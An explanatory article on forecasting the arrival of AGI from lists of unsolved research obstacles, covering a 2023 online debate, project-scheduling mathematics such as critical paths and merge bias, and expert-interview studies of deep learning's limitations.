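# Estimating time to AGI from the research obstacles that remain

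## Why a count of obstacles is not a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, and forecasters define the term differently. Many people who work on AI say AGI does not exist yet because current systems lack something, such as lasting memory or dependable planning. An obstacle here is a research problem that someone believes researchers must solve before anyone can build AGI.

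*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a public collection of obstacles, quotes an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared language models to his Tesla. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the car looks as if it can do everything when it drives itself, but still has "a long way to go in terms of reliability". This remark identifies an obstacle but doesn't include an estimate of how many years it will take to overcome.

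Estimating time from obstacles is a task for expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges. The questions must be precise enough that two experts who give the same answer mean the same thing. "How many obstacles remain?" is not that precise, because people divide problems differently. One researcher may count memory as one problem, while another counts storing facts, finding them again and revising them as three. The second researcher's count is higher, though both may expect the work to take the same amount of time.

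### The exchange of February 2023

In early 2023, staff of Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a short statement of their views on the race to AGI. They gave a significant probability to the race ending in less than five years. Five years earlier, they recalled, the path had seemed full of obstacles. Since then, developers had produced capable game-playing agents, models that handled images and speech, and better robots. The Conjecture staff now knew of no obstacle that would take more than six months to overcome once people put effort into it. They invited technically informed readers who disagreed to say so, but asked them not to name the obstacles.

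Many readers disagreed. One was willing to bet that ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences would name more than ten well-defined obstacles that did not entirely overlap, and warned against mistaking the six-month view for a common one in the field. Someone else replied that such authors would be right about the bottlenecks but wrong about the speed of progress, since few of them looked beyond their own problem. Another commenter described language researchers who had struggled for years with problems they thought unsolvable in the near future, then saw ChatGPT solve many of them, seemingly overnight. That story is second-hand and comes from the field where the surprise was greatest, but the point about speed does not depend on it. People can list the obstacles correctly and still infer the wrong dates from them.

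The answers that touched on time bear little relation to the number of obstacles.

| Respondent | View of the obstacles | View of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture staff | None that would last more than six months once work began | Significant probability of AGI in under five years |
| Commenter on conference authors | More than ten, from a sample of ten authors | No estimate |
| Commenter on serial work | Real bottlenecks, often short of time for steps that must follow one another | About ten years |
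| Commenter who saw "several large" obstacles | Large, and still unsolved after years in which capable people could have solved them | Unknown; possibly as soon as the following week |
| Recent machine-learning graduate | Several, chiefly the handling of situations unlike the training data | No AGI within twenty years |

The commenter in the fourth row concluded that there was no way to tell how long these problems would take, because two arguments conflicted. Machine-learning researchers were about to put vast effort into the problems, so a solution might come at any moment. But if the world had enough clever people to solve such problems once they became solvable, the problems should have been solved by 2020, and they had not been. A researcher who had worked in AI on and off since 1979 was similarly cautious about a single obstacle. He had seen no good work towards solving it and had no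 solution himself, but he considered both facts weak evidence, because new abilities kept emerging from larger models and the next generation might overcome the obstacle without anyone trying.

Part of the disagreement was about what AGI means. One commenter observed that robots were much further from human motor control than language models were from human writing, but thought this mostly irrelevant because the danger lay in reasoning and planning. Another took the unreliability of robots as a sign that something fundamental was still missing. A third asked what would distinguish "true" AGI, since the language models of the day already met the broadest definitions. Someone proposed a far stricter definition, a system that could carry technology into the far future without further substantial human help. People who use the strict definition will list different obstacles from people who use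 the broad one, so an interviewer who compares their counts without asking for definitions will learn very little.

### What six months leaves out

The Conjecture figure did at least give a standalone duration, meaning the time one obstacle would take to solve, counted from the start of serious work on it. The most concrete challenge to it came from a commenter whose own median for AGI was eight to nine years, and who pointed to how long well-funded teams had taken to reach much narrower goals. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, took at least a year and a half to reach human professional level. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, was an internal project for at least three years before the version DeepMind described in *Nature*. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota, took at least two and a half years to reach roughly professional level, and only in a restricted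 form of the game.

The commenter granted that researchers now had better tools and more computing power, and that neither company had assigned its whole staff to any of these projects. Even so, all three problems suited the methods of their time unusually well, and none took as little as six months. Three famous projects are a small sample. Adding failed efforts would lengthen the typical duration, while adding problems solved too quickly to be remembered as projects would shorten it. But a few counterexamples like these are still substantial evidence against a claim about every remaining obstacle.

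Another participant asked whether the doubters would still reject six months if companies spent a billion dollars on each problem. A time estimate given on its own depends on an unstated level of effort. "Serious work" might mean two doctoral students or the main effort of a large laboratory, and an expert who pictures the students will give a longer estimate than one who pictures the laboratory, even if they agree about how hard the problem is.

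The six-month figure also left out the start delay, the time that passes before serious work on an obstacle begins. Conjecture counted only the time "after efforts are invested", and nothing guarantees that anyone will invest them soon. An obstacle with a standalone duration of six months and a start delay of four years would take four and a half years to overcome. One reply said that machine learning researchers favor certain kinds of problems, so the field can produce many impressive papers without making similar progress on the true bottlenecks. Commercial incentives may also lengthen the delay. While companies can still improve their products by enlarging existing models, a problem that needs a new method may wait, then suddenly attract a great deal of effort when larger models no longer bring enough improvement.

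### Why some people withhold the names

The authors asked people not to name obstacles because they worried that doing so would speed up what they feared. If one unsolved problem separates present systems from a dangerous one, pointing to it may shorten the wait. A commenter who endorsed the request argued that there is no reason to name an obstacle if one is wrong about it, and that naming it brings disaster nearer if one is right.

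Another participant suggested how the harm might come about if AGI requires solving a finite set of problems and each researcher knows of only some of them. Researchers working alone tackle the problems they know and discover the rest later. If they pool their lists, they can work on more of the problems at once. A sceptic objected that anyone trying to build AGI would run into the obstacles anyway. The reply was that people often fail to recognise an obstacle they keep running into, and that a good formulation can take them a long way towards a solution. On this account, publishing a name for an obstacle mainly cuts the start delay. The effect is largest for obstacles that few people have noticed and should be close to nothing for a problem that already has its own conference sessions.

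Secrecy also has drawbacks. Several commenters complained that it was unhealthy for the debate to claim short timelines while asking critics to keep their best counterexamples to themselves. One pointed out that knowing the obstacles would help people judge how much time was left and what the first AGI systems would be unable to do. The researcher who had worked in AI since 1979 had mixed feelings about the request, and suspected that others were already working on the obstacle he had in mind. He later disclosed that it concerned agency, a system's capacity to pursue goals on its own. By then someone else had published a long article on the subject, so there was no longer any reason to keep it secret.

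Some participants proposed private disclosure as a compromise. A forecaster who expected AGI in about four years, and hoped to be wrong, offered to hear the names of the obstacles privately and promised never to use them to advance AI. Another commenter advised anyone with a major insight to ask a trusted person how major it really was. Private disclosure lets at least one other person examine the reasoning. Readers of a public forecast built on unnamed obstacles cannot do this. They cannot tell whether two people who each report one obstacle mean the same one, or check years later whether it was overcome on time.

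### Asking for added time

In a short reply, one person suggested that, to preserve the useful part of the information, people keep their obstacles to themselves but "do list how long you expect them to add to the finish line". The same person then gave the first estimate, saying that there were research hurdles on the way to AGI, but "only about three years' worth".

The important word is "add". Added time is how much later AGI arrives than it would if the obstacle did not exist, and it can differ a great deal from standalone duration. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers need four years of serious work to give AI systems a lasting memory, and that everything else AGI requires will take five years regardless. If work on memory begins today, it ends a year before the rest is ready, and the obstacle adds nothing. If nobody starts for three years, it ends in year seven and adds two years.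 The standalone duration is four years in both cases. Two experts with identical beliefs about the memory problem could therefore answer "four years" and "nothing" because they understood the question differently.

Asking how long an obstacle would delay AGI makes people consider what else would be happening while researchers worked on it, which counting obstacles does not. It also matters less how problems are divided, because memory as a whole causes the same delay whether someone regards it as one problem or three.

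The answer of three years is still incomplete as a forecast because it gives the time between two dates but neither date. Someone who thinks developers could assemble AGI almost at once without the hurdles would take it to mean AGI in about three years, while someone who expects five years of other necessary work would take it to mean about eight. The phrase "three years' worth" is also ambiguous. It may mean a three-year calendar delay, or an amount of research that would take three years at the present pace and less if the pace picks up. A single figure also doesn't show how sure its author is. Someone nearly certain of three years and someone who thinks one year and ten years about equally likely might both give a middling number.

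### Forecasting each capability separately

In late 2025, a contributor to another online forum made nearly the opposite proposal, which was to name the missing capabilities and forecast each one. The proposal responded to remarks by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In an interview that January, Hassabis had listed reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones at several levels) and long-term memory among the things that current models lacked. He also wanted consistent performance across all cognitive tasks and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. He gave two demanding examples of invention, devising the game of Go and arriving at relativity from what Einstein knew. He then said AGI was "probably three to five years away". The previous autumn, he had said "as soon as 10 years".

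The contributor could not see how the list fitted with the date, particularly as Hassabis seemed unsure that the list was complete. The contributor suggested asking people separately when researchers would solve continual learning (learning that goes on after training), world models (internal representations of how the world behaves), reasoning, hierarchical planning and the generation of creative ideas. Forecasters would first look up how long each problem had already gone unsolved. Papers on a form of hierarchical planning, for instance, go back to the early 1990s. The contributor guessed that this exercise would lengthen many or most people's timelines.

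That was an untested guess. The history of a problem is relevant evidence, but thirty years without a solution may include long stretches in which few people worked on it, with little computing power. Those stretches are better evidence of start delay than of difficulty. The contributor argued that most of the new money was going into larger language, image and video models and very little into the missing science. If so, the old pace might persist for some time, but it would be a poor guide if the money moved to that science.

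Separate forecasts give a date for each capability, not the time each one adds to the wait for AGI. Forecasters cannot simply add up the waiting times, because teams can work on different capabilities at once. But they can use the dates to check whether their forecasts are consistent. AGI cannot arrive before the last capability it strictly requires, so a forecaster who expects AGI in five years and dependable hierarchical planning in eight must revise one of the figures or accept that AGI does not require that kind of planning.

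## From separate durations to a finishing date

Engineers who plan large projects face much the same problem as a forecaster with a list of obstacles. They know roughly how long each task should take, and they need the date on which the last one will end. The methods they have used since the late 1950s rest on two rules. Tasks done one after another (in series) take the sum of their durations, and tasks done at the same time (in parallel) take as long as the longest of them. If X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ are the durations of n obstacles and work starts today, the finishing time T is

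- in series, T = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ
- in parallel, T = max(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

Ten obstacles that take six months each would take five years if solved one after another, two and a half years if the field can handle two at a time, and six months if solved all at once. The Conjecture staff's six-month limit on each obstacle is consistent with all three totals.

Most research combines obstacles that must be solved in order with others that can be worked on at the same time. Suppose obstacle A takes exactly two years to solve, B three and C four. Researchers cannot start on B until they have solved A, but they can work on C throughout. To find the finishing date, a planner adds up the durations along each chain of dependent tasks and takes the largest total. The chain from A to B takes five years and C takes four, so the work finishes after five years. A and B form the critical path, the chain that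 sets the finishing date. C could start a year late or take a year longer without changing that date, and planners call this spare year its float.

With fixed durations, the critical path also shows how much time each obstacle adds, which project managers call its drag. In *The Drag Efficient*, Devaux (2012) considered the lack of such measures a significant omission from project-management theory and scheduling software. An obstacle off the critical path, such as C here, has no drag. The drag of an obstacle on the path is its own duration or the smallest float among the tasks running beside it, whichever is less. A and B add one year each, because C would still take four years if either of them disappeared.

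### Three obstacles with uncertain durations

Nobody knows exactly how long an unsolved research problem will take, so each X has to be a probability distribution. From here on, A, B and C have independent, exponentially distributed durations with means of 2, 3 and 4 years. An exponential duration is memoryless, so the expected remaining time stays the same however long the work has already gone on. This suits a problem that depends on a new idea better than one that steady work gradually solves.

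The exponential distribution also has a wide spread, with a standard deviation equal to its mean. Task times in ordinary projects often vary about this much. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, reported ratios of standard deviation to mean for task times in several sets of project records. The ratios ranged from about 0.37 to above 2, with a median of about 1. They found that the lognormal distribution, which makes very short durations rarer than the exponential does, fitted the records well. Using another distribution would change the figures below somewhat, but the effects would remain.

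If the obstacles are solved one after another, the expected time to finish is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 years. Expected values add whatever the shapes of the distributions.

The parallel case takes more work, and it is easiest to begin with A and B alone. Researchers solve A at an average rate of 1/2 per year and B at 1/3 per year, so the first of the two solutions arrives at a rate of 5/6 per year, or after 1.2 years on average. A comes first with probability (1/2) ÷ (5/6) = 0.6. Since B's duration is memoryless, B then needs its full three years more on average. With probability 0.4 B comes first, and A needs another two. The expected time until both are solved is

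1.2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 years.

The University of Arizona's *Notes on Example 2.1* (2020) gives this argument for any two exponential durations and confirms it by integration. The same answer comes from adding the two means and subtracting the expected shorter duration, 5 − 1.2 = 3.8. With three obstacles, the rule is to add the means, subtract the expected shorter duration of each pair, and add back the expected shortest of all three:

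9 − (1.20 + 1.33 + 1.71) + 0.92 ≈ 5.7 years.

This is well above four years, the mean for the slowest obstacle, because any of the three may take unusually long and all three must be solved before the work is finished. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, explains the effect with dice. If the roll of a die sets each task's duration, one task averages 3.5 and two in series average 7. If two tasks run side by side, the next step must wait for the higher roll, which averages about 4.5. With ten dice, at least one will probably be a six.

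| Arrangement | Finish if each obstacle takes exactly its mean | Expected finish with exponential durations |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 9 years | 9 years |
| A, then B, with C alongside | 5 years | 6.5 years |
| All three at once | 4 years | 5.7 years |

The gap widens with the number of obstacles. Ten obstacles with exponential durations averaging six months take almost eighteen months on average to clear in parallel, compared with six months if each duration is fixed.

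### The same error in project planning

Planners call this effect merge bias because it arises where parallel paths merge. They encountered it almost as soon as they began scheduling with uncertain durations. In 1959, a team from the US Navy and the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton published the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), designed to track the development of the Polaris missile. As Ballesteros-Pérez describes it, PERT turns expert estimates into a mean and a standard deviation for each task, identifies the critical path, and adds up the means along that path alone. Its inventors admitted in passing that the resulting dates were always too early.

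The US Air Force commissioned MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* because PERT forecasts kept going wrong. By Ballesteros-Pérez's account, they found that the choice of distribution for single tasks hardly mattered, and that the serious errors came from ignoring all paths except the one expected to take longest. Unless one path was clearly longer than all the others, PERT underestimated the average finishing time and overestimated its variance. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes an actual project in which the bias was so large that a manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time very good when they were very poor. The bias is worst when parallel paths have similar means and large variances, which fairly describes a list of unsolved problems that an expert considers about equally hard.

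*Project Makespan Estimation* (2017) describes a test in which Yao and Chu measured the error on 20 artificial networks of 135 tasks each. PERT's estimate of the mean finishing time was off by 24% on average, compared with 2.42% for their own approximation. For A, B and C, an AGI forecast that uses the slowest obstacle's mean as its finishing date has an even larger error of about 30%, giving four years instead of 5.7.

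Merge bias also lowers the chance of meeting a deadline. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of two independent tests that each have a 60% chance of ending on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and a third such test lowers it to 22%. GAO's real example is a Coast Guard cutter with 57 tasks leading into its key delivery milestone. The programme's review had identified one risk. Even if each task had independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance of meeting the milestone would have been only about 56%.

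GAO recommends simulation, in which a computer draws a random duration for every task, works out the finishing date from the dependencies, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that end by a given year is the estimated probability of finishing by then. Exact calculation is rarely practical for large networks. *Exploiting Partial Correlations in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) notes that computing the expected length of the longest path is extremely hard in general, even with independent durations, though it is manageable for networks built only from series and parallel pieces. Simulating a dozen obstacles takes seconds, and the forecaster's main difficulty is deciding which obstacles depend on which.

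### Why added times do not sum to the total

With A, B and C in parallel, the expected time to finish all three is 5.7 years. Without A it would be 5.3 years, so A adds 0.4. By the same subtraction, B adds 1.0 and C adds 1.9.

| Obstacle | Mean duration | Chance of being the last one left | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 19% | 0.4 years |
| B | 3 years | 34% | 1.0 years |
| C | 4 years | 47% | 1.9 years |
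| Sum | 9 years | 100% | 3.3 years |

If an expert answered every question correctly, the added times would sum to 3.3 years, and an interviewer who used that total would underestimate the average wait by 2.4 years. Removing an obstacle saves time only if it would have been the last one left, and it saves only the time between solving the other obstacles and solving that one. Because the durations are memoryless, that time averages the obstacle's full mean. C's added time is therefore its 0.47 chance of being last multiplied by its mean of 4 years, or 1.9 years. For the first 2.4 years, on average, at least two obstacles are still open. Removing one of them would still leave another to wait for, so those years are not counted in any obstacle's added time.

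If two obstacles each take exactly four years and researchers work on both at once, removing either one saves no time, but removing both saves four years. Adding up the time saved by removing each obstacle separately therefore gives zero, even though the two together cause a four-year delay. If researchers work on the obstacles one after the other, each adds its full duration, so the sum equals the total delay.

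The mixed arrangement shows why we have to account for uncertainty before calculating added times. When A, B and C took exactly two, three and four years, C was not on the critical path and added nothing. With exponential durations, C outlasts A and B together often enough to add 1.5 years, more than the 1.2 years that A adds. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* lists misidentified critical paths among the known faults of the usual calculations. An expert who looks for the one obstacle holding up AGI may make the same mistake.

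An interviewer can recover the total by asking for added time in a fixed order. The question about each obstacle becomes how much sooner AGI would arrive without it, given that researchers have already solved the earlier ones on the list. Write T(ABC) for the expected finish with all three obstacles, T(BC) for the finish without A, and so on. The answers are then

- for A: T(ABC) − T(BC) = 5.7 − 5.3 = 0.4 years
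- for B, given that A is out of the way: T(BC) − T(C) = 5.3 − 4.0 = 1.3 years
- for C, given that A and B are out of the way: T(C) = 4.0 years

Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so when the interviewer adds the answers, only T(ABC) remains, and the total is 5.7 years. This works for any distributions and any dependencies. But "already solved" must mean solved today. If the expert imagines the earlier obstacles being solved on their usual dates, the later obstacles will have had years of work by then, and the answers will be too low.

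The order changes each obstacle's share of the total but not the total itself. In the order C, B, A, the answers are 1.9 years for C (down from 4.0), 1.8 for B and 2.0 for A. Averaging over all six orders gives 1.0 years for A, 1.9 for B and 2.8 for C. Experts who agree completely about the obstacles can therefore report very different figures for C if they answer in different orders.

AGI will probably also need work that nobody lists as an obstacle, such as building data centres and turning prototypes into usable systems. If that work takes exactly five years and runs alongside the research, the expected finish rises to 6.7 years, because the three obstacles together add only 1.7 years to the five. The fixed-order answers then sum to 1.7 years, and the forecaster must add five years to that sum to get a date.

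### Medians and most likely values

Expected durations are convenient because they can be added when obstacles are solved one after another. Experts often think in medians, the date by which they consider an event as likely as not to have happened, and medians do not add this way. An exponential duration with a mean of three years has a median of 2.1 years. Two such obstacles in series take a mean of six years and a median of 5.0, but their separate medians sum to only 4.2. The chance of finishing both within 4.2 years is about 40%.

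The distributions have long right tails, which pull each mean above its median. When these durations follow one another, an unusually short one cannot make up for an unusually long one, because no duration falls below zero. With A, B and C in series, their medians sum to 6.2 years, but the median of the total is 7.9 years, and the chance of finishing within 6.2 years is only about 35%.

If researchers work on all three obstacles in parallel, the median time to solve them all is 4.7 years. Using the longest individual median, C's 2.8 years, would underestimate it, because the chance that researchers will have solved all three by then is about 23%.

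Most likely values cause a similar problem. To address it, PERT's designers asked for an optimistic duration O, a most likely one L and a pessimistic one P, and estimated the mean as (O + 4L + P) ÷ 6. If an expert says that an obstacle will most likely take two years, but might take one or nine, this formula gives a mean of three years. For five such obstacles in series, adding the most likely values would give ten years instead of fifteen. Ballesteros-Pérez recommends asking directly for a mean and a standard deviation, and using the three-point formulas, with the formula for spread corrected, when the expert is unsure. A forecaster who has only medians can convert them to means by assuming a shape for the distribution. For exponential durations, the mean is the median divided by 0.69.

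### Late starts and shared researchers

The parallel figures so far assume that serious work on every obstacle begins today. If obstacle i has a start delay of dᵢ years, the parallel formula becomes T = max(d₁ + X₁, …, dₙ + Xₙ). Delaying the start of C by three years moves the expected finish from 5.7 to 7.6 years. The same delay to A moves it only to 6.8, because A would often have been solved well before the last obstacle.

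A late start also increases an obstacle's added time, as in the earlier example of lasting memory. C adds 1.9 years if work begins at once and 3.8 years if it begins in year three. A adds 0.4 and 1.5 years in the same two cases. When obstacles are tackled in series, a start delay counts in full only if it begins when the previous obstacle ends. If the delay overlaps with the earlier work, only the part left after that work ends counts.

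Parallel work also needs enough people and computing power for every obstacle at once. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) notes in its review of the field that the usual assumption that paths are independent fails when tasks share resources. If a single group divides its staff among A, B and C, each project moves more slowly. When speed is proportional to staff and the group reassigns people as each problem is solved, the expected finish is nine years, the same as if the group took the problems one at a time. Ten obstacles can take six months only if the field has ten groups able to work at full speed.

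### Obstacles that share their luck

Independence is a strong assumption for obstacles in one research field. If funding falls, or if AI research as a whole turns out harder than experts think, everything takes longer together. In series, correlation leaves the mean alone but changes the spread. As lecture slides from TU Delft set out, the variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair:

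Var(T) = Σ Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j.

A covariance is positive when two durations tend to run long together. In the parallel case, positive correlation also lowers the mean finishing time, because one obstacle is less likely to run unusually long when the others don't. With perfect correlation, all three obstacles take the same multiple of their mean durations, so C always takes twice as long as A.

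| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finish in series | 9.0 years | 9.0 years |
| Standard deviation in series | 5.4 years | 9.0 years |
| Expected finish in parallel | 5.7 years | 4.0 years |

Task durations are usually only partly correlated, and Trietsch and Baker model this by giving every task in a project a common factor. The duration of task j is Yⱼ = B × Xⱼ, where the Xⱼ are independent. B here is a random multiplier, not an obstacle, and is the same for every task. If the tasks in a series were independent, adding more of them would make the total more predictable relative to its length. With a common factor, the relative spread of the total never falls below that of B. Someone who splits one obstacle into twenty parts and treats them as independent will therefore be far too confident about the sum.

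The project records give some support to this model. For each of five related projects, Trietsch and Baker calculated the probability that an independent-task model had given to the project taking no longer than it actually did. If the model were sound, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two of the five were below 1% and another was above 99%. In a separate set of nine projects, eight would have missed the date that the model gave them a 90% chance of meeting, though mainly because the estimates were too optimistic on average. Both samples are small and none of the projects was AI research, but it is hard to see why obstacles to AGI would be more independent than the tasks in these projects.

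### Obstacles that may not be real, or that someone may bypass

An expert may doubt that an obstacle is real, suspecting that larger versions of present systems would get past it without any special effort. If C has probability p of being real, the expected time it adds is p times what it would be if C were certain to be real. At p = 0.5, C's contribution falls from 4.0 to 2.0 years in series and from 1.9 to about 0.9 years in parallel.

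When obstacles may turn out not to be real, the expected total time falls by a different proportion in series than in parallel. If A, B and C are each real with probability one half, independently, the series total halves from 9 to 4.5 years. The parallel total falls only from 5.7 to 3.6 years, because one real obstacle is enough to cause a long wait. Medians are even less useful here. If C has a 50% chance of being imaginary, its median duration is zero, yet it still adds two years on average in series.

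Researchers may also find a way around a real obstacle, so the wait ends when they find either a solution or a workaround. If each would take four years on average, with independent exponential durations, the first of them arrives after an average of two years. The expected time to get past all three obstacles then falls from 9 to 7 years in series and from 5.7 to about 4.4 years in parallel.

A single discovery could also remove all the obstacles at once. Suppose a general method that solves A, B and C arrives after ten years on average, again with an exponential waiting time. Even with that long an average wait, the method might arrive early, and this chance cuts the expected time to finish from 9 to 5.4 years in series and from 5.7 to 4.0 in parallel. Estimates collected one obstacle at a time will leave out this possibility unless someone asks about it separately.

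### Obstacles that nobody has listed

Hidden obstacles, the necessary problems that are not yet on anyone's list, push the date the other way. Their number N is uncertain, and so are their durations. If the hidden obstacles come one after another, their expected total is the expected number times the mean duration:

E[total] = E[N] × μ

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives this with the example of a shopper who visits a random number of shops and spends a random amount in each. If the shopper visits five shops, the expected spending is five times the mean amount per shop. Averaging over the possible numbers of shops gives the mean number of shops times the mean amount. An expert who expects two hidden obstacles, with a mean of three years each, should therefore add six years to a series forecast, raising the total for A, B and C from 9 years to 15.

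The formula assumes that every hidden obstacle has the same mean duration and that this mean does not depend on how many there are. The second assumption is doubtful for AGI. Suppose the field is equally likely to be easy, with one hidden obstacle lasting one year, or hard, with three lasting five years each. The expected number of obstacles is two and the mean duration, averaged over the two cases, is three years, so the formula gives six years. The true expected total is eight years, the average of 1 and 15. Experts who think a harder problem would have both more and longer hidden obstacles should estimate the total separately for each case and then average.

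Song (2026), in *Sums of Independent Random Variables*, a lecture from the University of California, Davis, also derives the variance of such a total, assuming that the durations are independent of one another as well. With σ² for the variance of a single duration,

Var(total) = E[N] × σ² + μ² × Var(N).

The first term comes from not knowing how long each obstacle takes, and the second from not knowing how many there are. If N follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for a count of independent rare events) with a mean of 2, and the durations are exponential with a mean of 3 years, each term is 18 and the standard deviation is 6 years. Knowing that there were exactly two hidden obstacles would lower the standard deviation to 4.2 years. The chance of no hidden obstacles is 14%.

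Song shows how to combine a random count with doubt about whether each counted item is real. If the number of suspected problems is Poisson with a mean of 4, and each is independently real with probability one half, then the number of real problems is Poisson with a mean of 2.

Multiplying the number of hidden obstacles by their duration overstates the time needed if researchers can work on them simultaneously. In the Poisson example, they would take about 4.0 years instead of six. If researchers discover the hidden obstacles only after solving A, B and C, even a field that works on every known obstacle at once must go through two rounds. The first takes 5.7 years on average and the second 4.0. The expected total is about 9.6 years, longer than the nine years that the three known obstacles would have taken in series.

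### Years of effort and years on the calendar

All these figures count years at a constant pace of research. If the pace changes, they are effort time, and a forecaster still has to convert them to dates. Suppose the pace is 1 today and doubles every D years, so that after t years it is 2^(t/D). The amount of work done by calendar time T is the area under this curve. Setting that area equal to W years of effort and solving for T gives

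T = D × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 ÷ D).

With W = 6 and D = 2, the bracket is 1 + 6 × 0.693 ÷ 2 = 3.08. Its base-2 logarithm is 1.62, so six years of work at today's pace take about 3.2 calendar years. The two-year doubling is only an illustration. How much AI has sped up research so far has to be measured.

At this rate of acceleration, the "three years' worth" of hurdles from the 2023 exchange, read as effort time, take 2.1 calendar years if they come first and 1.2 if they come after another three years of effort. The calendar time that obstacles add therefore depends on their place in the order, even when all the work is done in series.

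Start delays need separate treatment because faster research does not shorten a period in which nobody works on an obstacle. Research keeps speeding up during the delay, though, so the work takes less time once it begins. If six years of effort begin after a three-year delay, they take 1.6 calendar years, and the obstacle is overcome after 4.6 years. Adding the delay to the earlier figure of 3.2 years, which assumed an immediate start, would overestimate the total at 6.2 years.

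Converting the mean effort to calendar time gives too late a mean date, because acceleration shortens long durations proportionally more than short ones. For A, B and C in series, the mean effort of nine years converts to 4.1 calendar years, but the expected calendar time is about 3.8. The median can be converted directly, because speeding up the work never changes which of two outcomes takes longer. A simulation avoids this error in the mean by converting each run to calendar time before averaging.

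A falling pace has a larger effect. If the pace halves every two years, the field will never do more than 2.9 years' worth of work at today's rate, so it will never finish six years' worth. The formula also assumes everything speeds up by the same factor. A training run that needs three months of computing, or an experiment that must follow a system for a year, may take as long as before even when the researchers work twice as fast.

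## Surveys and interviews that ask what is missing or when AGI will come

For decades, researchers have asked AI experts what is missing for AGI and when it will arrive, but seldom both in the same study.

### Forty limitations

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked 25 experts what kept deep learning from matching human abilities. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks, the method behind today's language models. She considered the term AGI too ambiguous, so she asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. She defined HLMI as a system, or collection of systems, that performs like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

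Eight of the experts worked in machine learning and seven in other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Cremer chose them for the variety of their arguments and preferred people who were already familiar with HLMI. Most worked in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco, and 23 of the 25 were white men. With such a sample, the number of people who share a view means little, and she did not try to measure it.

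Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and followed a guide of open-ended questions. Cremer asked what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. She also asked whether the expert saw limitations that others seemed not to notice. She adapted the questions to each person's field, so she did not ask philosophers about adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model).

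The interviews produced a list of 40 limitations, published in 2021, including weaknesses in grammar, causal reasoning, memory and handling abstract concepts. Cremer kept each expert's own terms and left overlapping entries separate. She called the list a temporary best estimate. The true number could be larger, because some limitations were still unknown, or much smaller, because overlapping entries might describe the same problem.

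She then looked for questions that optimists and pessimists about deep learning both raised in support of opposite conclusions. There were five:

- Abstraction: do present neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Generalisation: does their success on new examples justify optimism?
- Explanatory models: does HLMI need compact causal models of the world, and can deep learning build them?
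- Planning: will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Intervention: must a system learn by acting in a complex real environment, and does deep learning allow this?

Optimists expected scale to bring progress, and one thought existing techniques would work with far more computing power and "some ingenuity and good ideas". Pessimists believed that essential insights were missing and that researchers might need to change their methods altogether. "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere," one said. Where a pessimist saw a limitation such as grammar as a sign of a missing insight, an optimist might expect deep learning to overcome it, or might think intelligence didn't require it. For a forecaster, these views imply anything from no added time to many years, yet the limitation appears on the list in the same words.

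Cremer chose not to ask for numbers because earlier surveys had produced widely scattered dates without the reasons behind them, and because experts with no training in forecasting tend to predict poorly, even in their own fields. One optimist volunteered some odds anyway. He argued that some reasonable views of AI research implied an even chance of HLMI within ten years, so anyone who put the chance at 0.1% had to be almost certain that those views were wrong. This is a good argument against extreme confidence, but it applies to the total time until HLMI, not to the time needed to overcome any of the 40 limitations.

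### A map of what depends on what

The critical-path calculation requires the order of the obstacles, which a list does not show. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a chapter that first appeared in 2021, proposed a way for groups of experts to work out that order.

The organisers first collect limitations of current AI, asking people only about what they know first-hand. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human capacities they find lacking in machines. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone, a capability that researchers still have to achieve. Cremer and Whittlestone advised against asking machine-learning researchers directly for milestones towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because that question lies outside their expertise.

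The experts then draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B or, if the organisers choose a stricter meaning, that B is impossible without A. Finally, the group looks for "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. A canary is a milestone that allows progress on many others or is the only route to an important one.

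To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone took the limitations from the 25 interviews and drew the arrows themselves, so they described the map as far from definitive. From it, they suggested three canaries. The first was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. The second was flexible memory itself, because it might unlock continual learning and the revision of old beliefs. The third was the ability to reason about things a scene doesn't directly show, such as number or intention.

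If each milestone had a duration, such a map would be enough to calculate a finishing date. Cremer and Whittlestone left timescales to future work. They doubted that numbers would help with a question as broad as HLMI, where numbers might give "a false sense of certainty".

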